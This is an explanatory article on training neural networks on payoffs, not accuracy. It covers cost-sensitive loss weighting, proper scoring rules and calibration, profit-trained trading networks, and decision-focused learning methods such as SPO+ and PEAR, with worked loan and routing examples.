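# Training neural networks on payoffs instead of accuracy

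## How accuracy, calibration and value differ

Payoff-weighted training counts each error a machine-learning model makes in proportion to the money it loses or the harm it does, whereas ordinary training counts every example the same. The difference matters when one kind of mistake is much worse than another. A hospital, for example, would rather call back a healthy patient for a second X-ray than send home a patient with pneumonia. Practitioners who weight errors this way usually accept lower accuracy, the share of cases the model classifies correctly, in return for higher value, the average payoff of the decisions they make using its outputs.

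Computer scientists call the subject cost-sensitive learning. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gave it the form that later work builds on. The paper starts from the observation that the best decision can be to act as though something is true when it probably isn't. For example, a bank may do well to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because the occasional fraud costs much more than an annoyed customer.

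### A lender with unequal errors

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a lender for identical loans, and 50 of them would default. Each repaid loan earns the lender 100 dollars, and each default loses 900.

If the lender approves everyone, it in effect predicts that everyone will repay, and it is right 95% of the time. It earns 100 dollars on each of the 950 good loans and loses 900 on each of the 50 bad ones, for a profit of 50,000 dollars. Suppose it instead uses a model and turns down 150 applicants, 40 of whom would have defaulted. Borrowers repay 840 of the 850 loans it makes. The 40 justified refusals and 840 good loans make 880 correct predictions, so accuracy drops to 88%, but profit rises to 84,000 − 9,000 = 75,000 dollars.

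The lender makes 70 more mistakes than before but earns 25,000 dollars more. It gives up 11,000 dollars by refusing 110 people who would have repaid, and saves 36,000 dollars by avoiding 40 defaults. With perfect foresight, it would earn 95,000 dollars.

The rule behind good decisions here comes from one line of arithmetic. If an applicant's probability of default is q, approving the loan earns on average

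100 × (1 − q) − 900 × q = 100 − 1,000q

dollars, and refusing it earns nothing. The two are equal at q = 10%. This is the break-even probability, and the lender should refuse anyone above it. An applicant with a 15% chance of default will very probably repay, and the lender should still say no. More generally, the break-even probability is the gain from a good loan divided by the sum of that gain and the loss on a bad one. Only the ratio counts, so a lender that earns 1,000 dollars and risks 9,000 should draw the line in the same place.

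Setting up the payoffs takes care. Elkan's example of getting them wrong is the German credit data set, a collection of bank-loan applicants that researchers still use for testing. Its cost table assigns 5 units to approving a defaulter, 1 unit to refusing a good customer and nothing to either correct decision. Elkan objected that a refusal produces the same cash flow whoever the applicant is, so both entries for refusal should be equal. The table counts the profit forgone on a refused good customer as a cost but leaves out the profit earned on an approved one. Suppose a bank has four customers, a good customer and a defaulter it approves and another of each it refuses. Its real cash flows add up to a loss of 4 units, whereas four borrowers who repay would bring a gain of 4. The difference is 8 units, but the table gives a difference of 6.

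The mistake doesn't change the cut-off. Break-even is one in six under both ways of counting, because the two entries for good customers shift by the same amount in the table. The mistake does harm when somebody reads the totals as money or uses them to compare banks with different customers. The lender above avoids the problem by measuring everything against refusing, which always earns zero.

### Loss functions and gradient descent

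A neural network passes an input, such as a loan applicant's income and repayment history, through layers of arithmetic to produce an output. The arithmetic uses many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training finds good values for them. For the lender, the output is the estimated probability of default, a number between 0 and 1.

Ho and Wookey (2020), in *The Real-World-Weight Cross-Entropy Loss Function*, describe how a neural network is trained. The network first processes training examples whose true outcomes are known. A loss function then computes a penalty that grows as the network's outputs get further from those outcomes. The computer uses calculus to work out how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves each one a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. This method is called gradient descent, and training repeats it many times. Given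 the data and the network's design, the trainer's aims affect the parameters mainly through the loss function.

Lost profit is hard to use directly as a loss function because profit moves in jumps. If the lender refuses everyone above 10% and an applicant's output slips from 14% to 13%, the decision stays the same and so does the profit. The derivative is zero, so gradient descent has no direction to go in. Accuracy has the same problem. Finocchiaro, Shah and Tambe (2025), in *Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-Consistency*, note that losses on discrete decisions are often intractable to optimize directly, so practitioners train on a stand-in (a "surrogate") and convert its outputs into decisions afterwards.

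Classification networks are usually trained on cross-entropy rather than accuracy. For each example, cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual outcome. If a borrower defaults, the penalty is 0.11 if the network had put the chance of default at 90%, 2.30 at 10%, and 4.61 at 1%. The penalty grows without limit as the network approaches certainty in the wrong answer. Minimizing cross-entropy is equivalent to maximum likelihood, the classical statistical method of choosing the model under which the observed data are most probable.

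The other common choice, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with a default counted as 1 and a repayment as 0. For a loan that defaults, the same three forecasts score 0.01, 0.81 and 0.98, and the worst possible score is 1.

### Proper losses and calibration

Glenn Brier published his score in 1950 to judge weather forecasts. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, he was the first to look for a score that forecasters could not expect to improve by misstating their beliefs. This property is now called propriety. A loss is proper if a forecaster who believes an event has probability q minimizes the expected penalty by stating q, and strictly proper if every other number gives a higher expected penalty. Cross-entropy and the Brier score are both strictly proper.

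Plenty of reasonable-looking losses are not. Take a group of applicants of whom exactly 10% default, and compare the average penalty for various stated probabilities under three losses. The last is absolute error, the plain distance between forecast and outcome:

| Stated probability | Cross-entropy | Brier score | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | infinite | 0.1000 | 0.10 |
| 5% | 0.346 | 0.0925 | 0.14 |
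| 10% | 0.325 | 0.0900 | 0.18 |
| 20% | 0.362 | 0.1000 | 0.26 |

Expected cross-entropy and Brier score are lowest when the predicted probability equals the true one. Expected absolute error is lowest at a prediction of 0 for any event less likely than not, so a network that minimized it would output 0 for every applicant with a default risk under 50%. That output is no use to a lender who needs to know whether an applicant's risk is above or below 10%.

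A network that reaches the minimum of a strictly proper loss therefore outputs true probabilities. True probabilities are calibrated, so 30% of the applicants with an output of 30% default. But calibration is a property of the outputs as a group, and a calibrated network may not distinguish between applicants. Since 50 of the lender's 1,000 applicants default, a network that outputs 5% for every applicant is perfectly calibrated, but it gives the lender no way to tell one applicant from another.

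*Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) reviews a standard way to separate these qualities, in which the average of any proper loss equals miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus uncertainty. Uncertainty is the loss from forecasting the overall rate for everyone, and discrimination is the improvement from sorting cases into groups with different rates. In the lender's case, the uncertainty term of the Brier score is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, which is exactly the score of the network that outputs 5% for everyone. Of the 150 applicants the other model picked out, 40 default (26.7%), and of the remaining 850, 10 default (1.2%). A model that outputs those two rates is just as well calibrated, and its score is about 0.039. The whole improvement comes from discrimination, which also earns the lender its extra 25,000 dollars.

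Optimizing for calibration alone can severely weaken discrimination. Resin re-examined a recalibration method that Gupta and Ramdas had recommended in 2022 for its low calibration error. The method sorts forecasts into bins and replaces each one with the observed frequency in its bin, so pictures with quite different outputs can end up with the same number. Across seven image classifiers that sorted photographs into 100 categories, it cut the miscalibration term by more than 90%, but the share of pictures classified correctly fell from 77.5% to 48.3%.

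Good discrimination does not increase profit by itself either. The lender's better model never outputs a default probability above 26.7%, so a lender who rejects only applicants who are more likely than not to default will approve all 1,000 and earn the same 50,000 dollars as with no model. Scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning, nonetheless uses a 50% threshold unless the user changes it. The library's guide, *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, describes this as "most likely not optimal". A 50% threshold is right when the two kinds of error cost the same, and accuracy also counts them equally.

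Poor calibration may not reduce a model's value. If the model output 40% and 5% instead of 26.7% and 1.2%, a lender with a 10% cutoff would refuse the same 150 people. If every output were a third of what it should be, 8.9% and 0.4%, the lender would approve everyone and lose the extra 25,000 dollars. For this lender, an error in a probability matters only if it moves an applicant across the break-even cutoff.

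Finocchiaro and colleagues found that less accurate models can have a lower average cost. They trained simple linear models on samples of 500 applicants from the German credit data, counting a missed defaulter as five times as costly as a refused good customer, and averaged the results over 100 runs. Models trained on ordinary cross-entropy were 69.2% accurate, with an average cost of 0.796 units per applicant. Models trained on a cross-entropy that weighted the two kinds of applicant by those costs were only 50.3% accurate, but their average cost was 0.627.

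### What a weight of 9 does to the output

The simplest way to include payoffs in training is to multiply each example's loss by a weight that depends on its class. The lender loses nine times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so it weights defaults by 9 and repaid loans by 1. We can then work out exactly what the network should output.

Consider applicants whose true default probability is q, and let p be the network's output for them. The average weighted cross-entropy is

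L(p) = −9q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p).

Its derivative with respect to p is −9q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p). Setting that to zero gives 9q(1 − p) = (1 − q)p, and solving for p gives

p = 9q / (9q + 1 − q).

The second derivative is positive everywhere, so this is the only minimum. The weighted loss is no longer proper. For applicants with a 10% risk, it averages 2.17 at an output of 10% and 1.25 at an output of 50%. Weighting the Brier score the same way gives the same formula. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) proves a version for any number of classes and any strictly proper loss, in which the best output for a class is its weight times its true probability, divided by the sum of those products over all classes.

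| True default probability q | Best weighted output p | Average profit from approving |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.16 | 80 dollars |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.79 | −200 dollars |

The break-even applicant gets an output of exactly 0.5, because the output is at least 0.5 when 9q is at least 1 − q, or when q is at least 10%. So a lender who trains with the weight and refuses everyone above 0.5 makes the same decisions as one who knows the true probabilities and refuses everyone above 10%. But the weight distorts the scale. True risks from 0 to 10% take up the lower half, and those from 50% to 100% fit between 0.9 and 1. An output of 0.79 therefore does not mean a 79% chance of default, although anyone who knows the weight can use the formula to recover the true probability.

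A weight of 9 has the same effect on the loss as including every defaulter in the training data nine times. Among 1,000 applicants with a 10% risk, 100 default and 900 repay, so the copying produces 900 of each. The network's output of 0.5 is an accurate probability for this enlarged population. In the lender's full pool, the copying increases the defaulters from 50 among 1,000 applicants to 450 among 1,400, which raises the default rate from 5% to 32%.

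People had been rebalancing training data like this for some time before 2001, when Elkan observed that nobody had published the general formula for doing it correctly, and supplied one with a proof. For a learning method that uses a threshold of 0.5, the formula multiplies the number of examples in the common class by t/(1 − t), where t is the break-even probability. If t is 10%, the multiplier is 1/9. Counting each repaid loan as a ninth of an example has the same effect as counting each default nine times, because multiplying every weight by a constant does not change where the training loss is lowest.

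### Where the payoffs enter

The lender can put the payoffs into the loss, train the network, and use a cutoff of 0.5. Or it can train on plain cross-entropy and use the payoffs only afterward, to set the cutoff at 10%, which is called ex post weighting. If the network reaches the best possible output for every applicant, the lender refuses the same people either way.

Weighting training by the cost of each kind of mistake can lower a network's average cost while raising its error rate. Ho and Wookey used a standard set of images of handwritten digits and had one digit stand for a rare disease, so that it made up about 1% of the data. They priced a missed case at 2,000 dollars and a false alarm at 100. Over 100 such data sets, ordinary networks with a cutoff of 0.5 had an error rate of 0.37% and an average cost of 5.78 dollars per image. Networks trained with the costs as weights had an error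 rate of 0.91% and an average cost of 2.81 dollars per image. On average, the weighted networks missed 16 cases and raised 127 false alarms, while the ordinary networks missed 45 and raised 13.

That is a large saving, but Ho and Wookey did not test the ordinary networks with a cutoff at the break-even probability, which at those prices is 100/2,100, a little under 5%. The closest they came was a cutoff chosen to maximize F1, a measure of how well a classifier finds rare cases that ignores money. This alone lowered the cost to 4.11 dollars. So the costs plainly have to enter somewhere, but the experiment doesn't show whether they have to enter during training.

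Finocchiaro and colleagues describe a "prevalent debate" over whether it matters in practice where payoffs enter the process. Some researchers train on the payoff, some learn the probabilities first and apply the payoffs afterwards, and some look for a loss that is strictest near the break-even point. The first two approaches are statistically equivalent, they note, given infinite data and a model flexible enough to represent anything, but no lender has either.

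## The case for training on the payoff

Every real model has limited flexibility and data, so it gets some probabilities wrong. Training determines where those errors fall, and cross-entropy doesn't account for how much each one reduces the payoff.

Suppose the lender's model can use only one of two yes-or-no facts about each applicant. The first is whether the applicant owns a home. Half of the 1,000 applicants do, and 0.2% of them default, compared with 9.8% of the other half. The second is whether the applicant missed a bill last year. A hundred applicants did, and 15% of them default, compared with 3.9% of the other 900.

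| Fact used | Cross-entropy | Brier score | Best decision | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owns a home | 0.168 | 0.0452 | Approve everyone | 50,000 dollars |
| Missed a bill | 0.190 | 0.0464 | Refuse the 100 who did | 55,000 dollars |

Home ownership gives better forecasts on both measures, so ordinary training picks it. But the forecast risk is just under the 10% break-even point even for applicants without a home, so the lender approves everyone and earns what it would earn with no model. The missed bill is a weaker predictor, but using it earns the lender 5,000 dollars more because it puts 100 people above the cutoff. The lender can't tell from the forecasts that the missed bill is the better choice and has to compare the payoffs.

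### The Montreal trading experiments

Bengio (1998), in *Using a Financial Training Criterion Rather than a Prediction Criterion*, made the argument in a general form. It concerns a system with two parts. The first predicts something, such as stock returns, and the second turns the predictions into decisions, such as how much of each stock to hold. The usual practice is to train the first part on squared error until no small change in its parameters lowers the error, then tune the second until no small change in its parameters raises the payoff.

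At that point, the payoff will generally still have a nonzero slope with respect to the first part's parameters, because the procedure never brought it to zero. A small step up that slope raises the payoff further. The exception is when the parameters that minimize squared error also happen to maximize the payoff, as the two-step method assumes. So training both parts together on the payoff can reach a higher payoff on the training data with the same number of parameters. Whether the gain carries over to new data depends on overfitting.

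Bengio tested the idea on 35 large Canadian companies plus cash, using monthly data from December 1984 to February 1995. One very small network, with about three hidden units, scored every stock each month from five inputs, two about the economy and three about the company and its recent share price. A trading module turned the scores into a portfolio, and each stock trade cost 1% of its value.

In one version, the network learned to predict each stock's return over the next three months by minimizing squared error. Its predictions went to a trading rule whose settings Bengio had picked by judgment and some trial and error. In the other version, gradient descent trained the network together with a smooth form of the trading rule, and the quantity to maximize was

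C = Σ (log R + log L),

with one term for each month. R is the factor by which price changes and dividends multiply the portfolio's value that month, and L is the fraction of it that remains after trading costs. The sum is the logarithm of final wealth divided by starting wealth.

Bengio trained on the first 33 months, used the next 18 to decide when to stop training, and tested on the 18 after that. He then lengthened the training period by 18 months and repeated the process until the test periods covered the six years from March 1989. He ran everything ten times from different random starting parameters.

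| Training criterion | Yearly return above buy-and-hold, training periods | Yearly return above buy-and-hold, test periods | Total yearly return, test periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 8.9 points | 2.9 points | 9.7% |
| Profit | 19.9 points | 7.4 points | 14.2% |

Buying equal amounts of all 35 stocks and holding them returned 6.8% a year over the test periods. Results varied little across the ten runs, with standard deviations of 1.2 points for squared error and 1.6 for profit. But all the runs traded the same stocks over the same six years, so that spread doesn't show how the methods would compare in another market or decade. The two versions differed in their trading rules as well as their loss functions, so we can't tell how much of the 4.5-point gap came from each.

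Bengio repeated the test on artificial returns generated from a network with ten hidden units plus noise, so that a three-unit network could not match it. Training on profit raised the average excess return on this data from 4.6% to 6.9%.

He had turned to profit after noticing that it rose and fell during training while squared error steadily improved. Pfeffer, Kruijssen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the CZAR Loss*, show how squared error can mislead a trader. In their model, returns average zero with a variance of 1, and a forecaster predicts a tenth of the true return plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. This forecaster gets the direction right 56% of the time, which is valuable in a market. But its average squared error is 0.9² + 0.5² = 1.06, which is worse than the 1.00 from always predicting zero.

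The comparison overstates the case against squared error. Multiplying every prediction by 0.38 lowers the squared error to 0.96 without changing the direction of any prediction, and a network trained on squared error can learn this shrinkage. Even then, the useful forecast has an error of 0.96 and the useless one 1.00, and a small network trained on a few years of monthly data could easily miss a difference that small.

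Ghosn and Bengio, in *Multi-Task Learning for Stock Selection*, trained every network on profit and varied how much of the network the 35 stocks shared. Over a five-year test, buy-and-hold returned 8.3% a year, and one network for all the stocks returned 13.0%. Networks that shared only their hidden layer returned 23.4%, and fully separate networks returned 22.8%. Letting the parameters differ between stocks added about ten percentage points a year, more than twice what Bengio had gained earlier by changing the loss and the trading rule. With a second hidden layer, however, the fully separate networks returned only 9.1%.

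Chapados and Bengio (2002) compared the two approaches more carefully in *Cost Functions and Model Combination for VaR-based Asset Allocation using Neural Networks*. They divided money among 14 sectors of the Toronto market, using monthly data from 1971 to 1996. Some networks learned to forecast returns by minimizing squared error, and a standard formula that balances expected return against variance turned the forecasts into a portfolio. Others output the portfolio directly and were trained on profit. To make the portfolios comparable, they scaled each one so that, by their estimate, it would lose more than one dollar in only 5% of months.

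They tried 48 combinations of network size and regularization (penalties that keep a network simple) for each type of model. On average across these combinations, the forecasting networks earned about 2.5 cents more per month than the profit-trained ones, a statistically significant difference. In the runs with a light penalty on unhelpful inputs, one kind of profit-trained network earned 2.2 cents more than the forecasting networks. That network also received its own previous portfolio as an input, which let it avoid needless trades. Its advantage is weaker evidence than the full average because it comes from a favorable range of settings.

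They also combined networks with different settings into committees. With five hidden units, the forecasting committee earned 15.6 cents a month and the best type of profit-trained committee earned 13.8, with standard errors of 4 to 6 cents, while the market earned 0.9. Chapados and Bengio concluded that profit-trained networks are considerably more sensitive to their settings, which makes sense given how much more they have to learn. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent on a Portfolio Management Training Criterion* (2003), Dorion and Bengio describe a similar result from an earlier comparison that Chapados made in 2000. Forecasting did significantly better overall, but the profit-trained model matched it at some settings.

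The large advantage seen in 1998 had disappeared. One likely reason is that the two-step method had improved. In 1998 it fed the forecasts into a hand-tuned rule, and in 2002 it fed them into a formula that chose the portfolio that would be best if the forecasts were right.

### Weighting each example by its own payoff

The lender's weight of 9 depends only on the class, because all its loans are identical. When payoffs vary from case to case, each case can have its own weight. Let r be what an action earns in a given case, such as the return on a stock over the next day. The label is 1 if r is positive and 0 if it is negative, and the weight on the case's cross-entropy is |r|, the size of the gain or loss.

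For cases that look alike to the network, let G be the average gain, counting every fall as zero, and let S be the average loss, counting every rise as zero. The average weighted loss at an output of p is

L(p) = −G log p − S log(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = G / (G + S). This is more than 0.5 exactly when G is greater than S. The expected return is G − S, so the output exceeds 0.5 exactly when the asset is worth buying.

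Take an asset that rises 1% nine times in ten and falls 12% the rest of the time. Here G is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and S is 0.1 × 12 = 1.2, so the best output is 0.9 / 2.1 = 0.43. A trader who follows it bets on a fall and is wrong nine times in ten, but earns 0.3% per bet on average. An ordinary classifier would output 0.9, and a trader who followed that would be right nine times in ten but lose 0.3% per bet on average.

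The output gives the direction of the bet but not its size, because the expected return is (2p − 1) × (G + S) and the network doesn't output G + S, the average size of a move. An asset that rises 0.1% nine times in ten and otherwise falls 1.2% also gets an output of 0.43, but a trader can make only a tenth as much from it.

Weights also don't help the lender who can use only one fact. If each default counts nine times as much, the average weighted cross-entropy is 0.47 with home ownership and 0.59 with the missed bill. Training still selects home ownership, and the lender still earns 50,000 dollars. The logarithm in the loss still rewards distinguishing a 0.2% risk from a 9.8% risk, even though that distinction doesn't change any decision.

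Guo and Qiu (2025), in *Pursuing Top Growth with Novel Loss Function*, applied return weights to American stocks. They multiplied the cross-entropy loss by the size of the next day's return, capped at 50% so that a few extreme days don't dominate. They used five labels instead of the simple version's two. A "strong buy" rises at least 3%, a "buy" rises 1% to 3%, a "hold" moves less than 1% either way, and "sell" and "strong sell" mirror the two "buy" labels. A small network of about 53,000 parameters estimated the probability of each label from 20 days of price and volume data. Each stock's score was its "buy" probability plus twice its "strong buy" probability, minus its "sell" probability and twice its "strong sell" probability. They held the ten highest-scoring stocks each day.

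They compared it with the same type of network trained with plain cross-entropy and with squared error. They also report the Sharpe ratio, the standard measure of return for a given amount of risk. It is the average return minus the interest rate on safe assets, divided by the standard deviation of returns, and traders usually state it per year.

| Loss | Yearly return, 2005–2010 | Sharpe ratio | Yearly return, 2019–2024 | Sharpe ratio |
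|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return-weighted cross-entropy | 37.6% | 0.97 | 61.7% | 1.18 |
| Plain cross-entropy | 17.7% | 0.56 | 33.7% | 0.79 |
| Squared error | 48.1% | 0.97 | 53.9% | 1.00 |

The weights roughly doubled the return of plain cross-entropy in both periods. Against squared error, which already penalizes large misses more heavily, the weighted loss did better in one period and worse in the other. Guo and Qiu suggest that squared error has become overused since 2010 and that the market has adjusted to it, but two periods are too few to establish that. All the returns are probably too high, because the stocks were chosen by average trading volume over the whole period, which nobody could have known at the start. This bias should affect the comparison between losses less than it affects the returns themselves.

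The weighted network was worse at ranking stocks in general. A strategy that buys the top tenth of stocks and bets against the bottom tenth had a Sharpe ratio of 0.31 with the weighted loss and 0.80 with squared error in the first period, and 0.13 and 0.33 in the second. Guo and Qiu attribute this to the network learning to identify stocks that are about to move a lot but often failing to predict the direction, so that it raises the probabilities of both extremes.

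The five labels also stop the output from tracking the expected return. Suppose a stock rises 2% with a probability of 70% and falls 4% otherwise, so its expected return is +0.2%. The weighted loss already gives the fall twice the weight of the rise because it is twice as large, and the score then doubles that weight because the fall is labelled "strong sell". The score is therefore negative, although the stock is worth buying.

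### Profit or the Sharpe ratio as the loss

A more direct approach is to have the network output positions, meaning how much of each asset to hold, with negative numbers for bets that the price will fall. The profit is the sum of each position times its asset's return, and the loss is the negative of that profit. Training on this loss directly causes several problems.

If a set of positions makes money on the training data, doubling them doubles the profit, so the loss has no minimum and gradient descent keeps enlarging the positions. Limiting each position to between −1 and 1 stops this, but then the best position is at one of the limits unless the expected return is exactly zero. A tiny change in an asset's expected return can therefore flip its position from one limit to the other.

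The gradients are also very noisy. The gradient of the profit with respect to a position is the asset's return. If a stock gains 0.05% on an average day but typically moves 2%, a single day's return gives almost no information about which way the position should go.

In *Directly Learning Stock Trading Strategies Through Profit Guided Loss Functions*, Kar, Rajakrishnan and colleagues (2025) trained networks to trade 50 large American stocks. The sign of each output determined whether to buy or bet against a stock, and its size determined how much money to commit. The resulting strategies were volatile, possibly, they suggested, because the gradient jumps when an output crosses zero. Replacing the sign with a steep but smooth curve made training steadier but reduced profits somewhat.

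The Sharpe ratio removes the reward for larger positions, because doubling them doubles both the average profit and its standard deviation. But this leaves the size of the positions undetermined. Chapados and Bengio found the same problem in their risk-adjusted profit. For almost any setting of the network's parameters, the loss was flat in some direction, and training sometimes diverged severely. They added a penalty that grows as the sum of the squared outputs gets further from a chosen value, in their case 0.9. The choice of value matters little because they rescale the portfolio afterwards. In the experiments on the 14 sectors, they instead penalized the distance from a reference portfolio that held each sector in proportion to its market value.

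A Sharpe ratio is also computed from a whole history of trades, so the loss does not split into one term per example. Trading costs link the months too, because each month's portfolio affects the cost of the next month's trades. Bengio therefore had to send gradients backward through the entire sequence of months. Dorion and Bengio trained a network on the Sharpe ratio of a portfolio of options (contracts to buy or sell a stock at a set price). The ratio improved very slowly, and a different optimization method quickly got stuck. Their computer's memory limited them to 1,164 options on five stocks.

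In *Finance-Grounded Optimization For Algorithmic Trading*, Khubiyev, Semenov and colleagues (2026) tried several fixes on 61 cryptocurrencies. They divided the average profit by its variance instead of its standard deviation, which avoids a square root and gives smoother gradients. Doubling the positions halves this ratio, so the loss favors small positions, although the paper describes it as insensitive to position size. That description would be correct if they had used the standard deviation. They also forced the positions to add up to zero, capped their overall size, and penalized the network for replacing less than 30% or more than 100% of its portfolio per day. The lower limit matters because a network trained with trading costs may learn never to trade.

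A recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step, had a Sharpe ratio of −0.46 when trained with squared error, 1.36 with a Sharpe loss, and 1.76 with a loss based on the largest fall from a previous peak. Plain linear regression had the best result in the main comparison, at 2.10. It also minimizes squared error, so squared error alone can't explain the recurrent network's failure. However, the regression model traded about eight times as much as the best recurrent network, and the tests did not include trading costs. When Khubiyev and colleagues trained networks to combine 20 trading strategies, some Sharpe ratios exceeded 7, which they attribute mostly to frequent trading without costs.

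The most impressive result for this approach is a Sharpe ratio of 4.06, from Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Optimizing portfolio weights with machine learning*. Their network outputs a weight for every stock on the main American exchanges, over 6,000 in an average month, from 94 characteristics of the company and its industry. The method works as follows:

1. A curve that levels off at both ends limits each weight, so that no stock counts for more than it would if the portfolio were split equally among a tenth of all stocks.
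2. The code subtracts the average weight, so that bets on rises and falls balance, and the loss includes a penalty if the total size of the bets exceeds a fixed limit.
3. The rest of the loss is the negative of the portfolio's monthly return, plus a penalty for risk. A penalty on all large returns made training unstable, because it also punished large gains. Yuan and Zhang therefore penalize only months with a return below 10%, by the square of the shortfall.
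4. They retrain the network every year from 1987 to 2021 on all the data since 1957, and test it on the following 12 months.

For comparison, they trained a network of the same design on the same inputs to predict returns by minimizing squared error. They then bought the tenth of stocks with the highest predictions and bet against the lowest tenth, with equal amounts in each. This two-step method had a Sharpe ratio of 2.64.

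Part of the gap between 2.64 and 4.06 comes from the risk penalty and the freedom to vary the weights. The two-step method had neither, and a stronger version of it would have forecast risk as well as return. The fairest comparison uses the network trained on return alone, and uses its outputs only to pick the top and bottom tenth of stocks. That version had a Sharpe ratio of 3.49, a higher average return than the two-step method, and less volatility. Both methods used the same inputs, design and trading rule, so this is good evidence that training on the payoff led to better stock selection over this period.

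The results do not show that an investor could have achieved a Sharpe ratio near 4.06. That figure ignores trading costs, and much of the profit comes from small companies whose shares rarely trade. When Yuan and Zhang weighted the chosen stocks by company size, the Sharpe ratio fell to 1.47, compared with 1.31 for the two-step method. All the results come from a single random seed, so we don't know how much they would vary between runs. The list of characteristics comes from a study published in 2020, close to the end of the test period, and an investor in 1987 would not have known which ones researchers would later find useful.

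Yuan and Zhang also estimated what would happen with a billion dollars on each side of the portfolio. They assumed that buying 10% of a stock's monthly trading volume raises its price by 2%.

| Method | Sharpe ratio before costs | Sharpe ratio after costs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on risk-adjusted return | 4.06 | 0.26 |
| Trained on squared error, equal amounts | 2.64 | 0.14 |
| Trained on squared error, weighted by company size | 1.31 | 0.77 |
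| Trained on risk-adjusted return after costs | not reported | 1.95 |

The network with the best result before trading costs did worse after them than an ordinary forecast with a cruder trading rule. When Yuan and Zhang included the costs in the loss, the network avoided stocks that were expensive to trade and reached 1.95. This is the best evidence in their paper for training on the payoff, but it also shows how much the result depends on defining the payoff correctly, since training on a profit measure that left out a large cost produced a nearly worthless portfolio.

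### Training through an optimizer

Many decisions are more complex than whether to buy something. For example, a delivery company predicts travel times on every road, then uses software to choose the fastest route. Decision-focused training trains the predictor on the quality of the final decision. The usual loss is regret, the payoff lost by basing the decision on predicted values instead of the true ones.

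Suppose there are two routes, and their true costs are 10 and 11. The company takes whichever has the lower predicted cost.

| Predicted costs | Sum of squared errors | Route taken | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.6 and 10.4 | 0.72 | Second | 1 |
| 4 and 20 | 117 | First | 0 |
| 15 and 16 | 50 | First | 0 |

The first pair of predictions is excellent by ordinary standards but leads to the wrong route, while the second leads to the right one despite a squared error over 160 times as large.

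*Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) gives an example in which a limited model can't both fit the data as well as possible and lead to good decisions. A company chooses between two routes. One always costs 1, and the cost of the other depends on conditions such as the weather, summarized by a number x. That cost is a curved function of x, but the model can only fit a straight line. The line that fits the data best crosses a cost of 1 at x = 4, while the true cost crosses it at around x = 1, so the company picks the wrong route for every x in between. A line that fits much worse but crosses 1 near x = 1 leads to nearly perfect decisions.

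Regret, like the lender's profit, changes in jumps. With predictions of 10.6 and 10.4, it stays at 1 until the first prediction drops below 10.4, then falls to 0, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The same is true of any linear program, a problem in which the costs add up in proportion to what the company does and the constraints are straight lines. The best solution lies at a corner of the set of allowed choices. Small changes in the predicted costs leave it at the same corner, and larger ones make it jump to another.

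The best-known way around this is a substitute loss called SPO+, which Elmachtoub and Grigas introduced in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (2022). It is convex in the predictions, which means it is bowl-shaped with no false bottoms, and it is never smaller than the regret. For the two routes, with a and b as the predicted costs, it works out as

SPO+ = max(0, 1 + 2(a − b)),

where the 1 is the true difference between the routes. The predictions 10.6 and 10.4 give 1.4. This has a useful slope, since lowering a or raising b reduces it. Once b exceeds a by at least 0.5, half the true difference, the loss is zero and training leaves the predictions alone. Both 4 and 20 and 15 and 16 satisfy this. The loss therefore asks for the right route with some margin to spare and doesn't ask for accurate costs.

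Lee, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error*, found a simple formula for the gradient of the regret itself. It applies when the total cost curves upward as the company does more of something, so that the best solution moves smoothly as the predictions change. Three conditions have to hold. The curvature must be strictly positive, the constraints that currently limit the solution must not duplicate one another, and each of them must really be holding the solution back. If the predicted costs are ĉ and the true costs are c, then the gradient of the regret with respect to the predictions is

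P(ĉ − c).

Without P, the regret gradient would be the gradient of half the squared error. P first divides the error by the curvature, so errors count for more in directions where the solution moves easily. It then removes the parts of the error that can't affect the decision because they point in directions the constraints don't allow the solution to move.

For example, the company might split its traffic between the two routes, with shares z₁ and z₂ that add up to 1 and an added congestion cost of ½(z₁² + z₂²). With predictions of 10.6 and 10.4, the best split is 40% and 60%. The company can only shift traffic from one route to the other, so P subtracts the average error from each error. The errors are +0.6 and −0.6, which average zero, so P leaves them unchanged. Gradient descent then lowers the first prediction and raises the second, which is the right correction. If the predictions were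 15 and 16, both 5 too high, P would remove the whole error, which is also right because adding 5 to both routes doesn't change which is better.

Lee and colleagues turned the formula into a training method called PEAR. Linear programs have no curvature, so they add a small artificial curvature like the congestion cost above. Even then the gradient is often weak, because small changes in the predictions don't move a solution that sits at a corner. They therefore add back some of the error that P removed, so that the predictions keep changing until the decision changes. On these problems, the method that performs best combines regret with ordinary prediction error.

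They tested it on finding the cheapest path through a 5 × 5 grid and on packing the most valuable items into a limited space. The predictor was linear and the true relationship was increasingly curved. With the most curved relationship, the average regret as a share of the best possible result was:

| Training method | Cheapest path | Packing |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 15.4% | 2.29% |
| SPO+ | 4.4% | 0.76% |
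| PEAR | 4.2% | 0.44% |

On the path problem, all three methods had regret below 0.2% when the relationship was only slightly curved, so the gain came from cases the linear model could not fit. The difference between PEAR and SPO+ on this problem was within random variation. Squared error trained fastest on it, taking about 9 seconds with the most curved relationship, compared with 38 for PEAR.

They also tested PEAR on choosing a portfolio from the 100 largest American companies. Regret was 85.4% with PEAR and 90.8% with squared error, but PEAR's results varied by about 7 points between the five runs. The average Sharpe ratio rose from 0.92 to 1.44, again with a wide spread.

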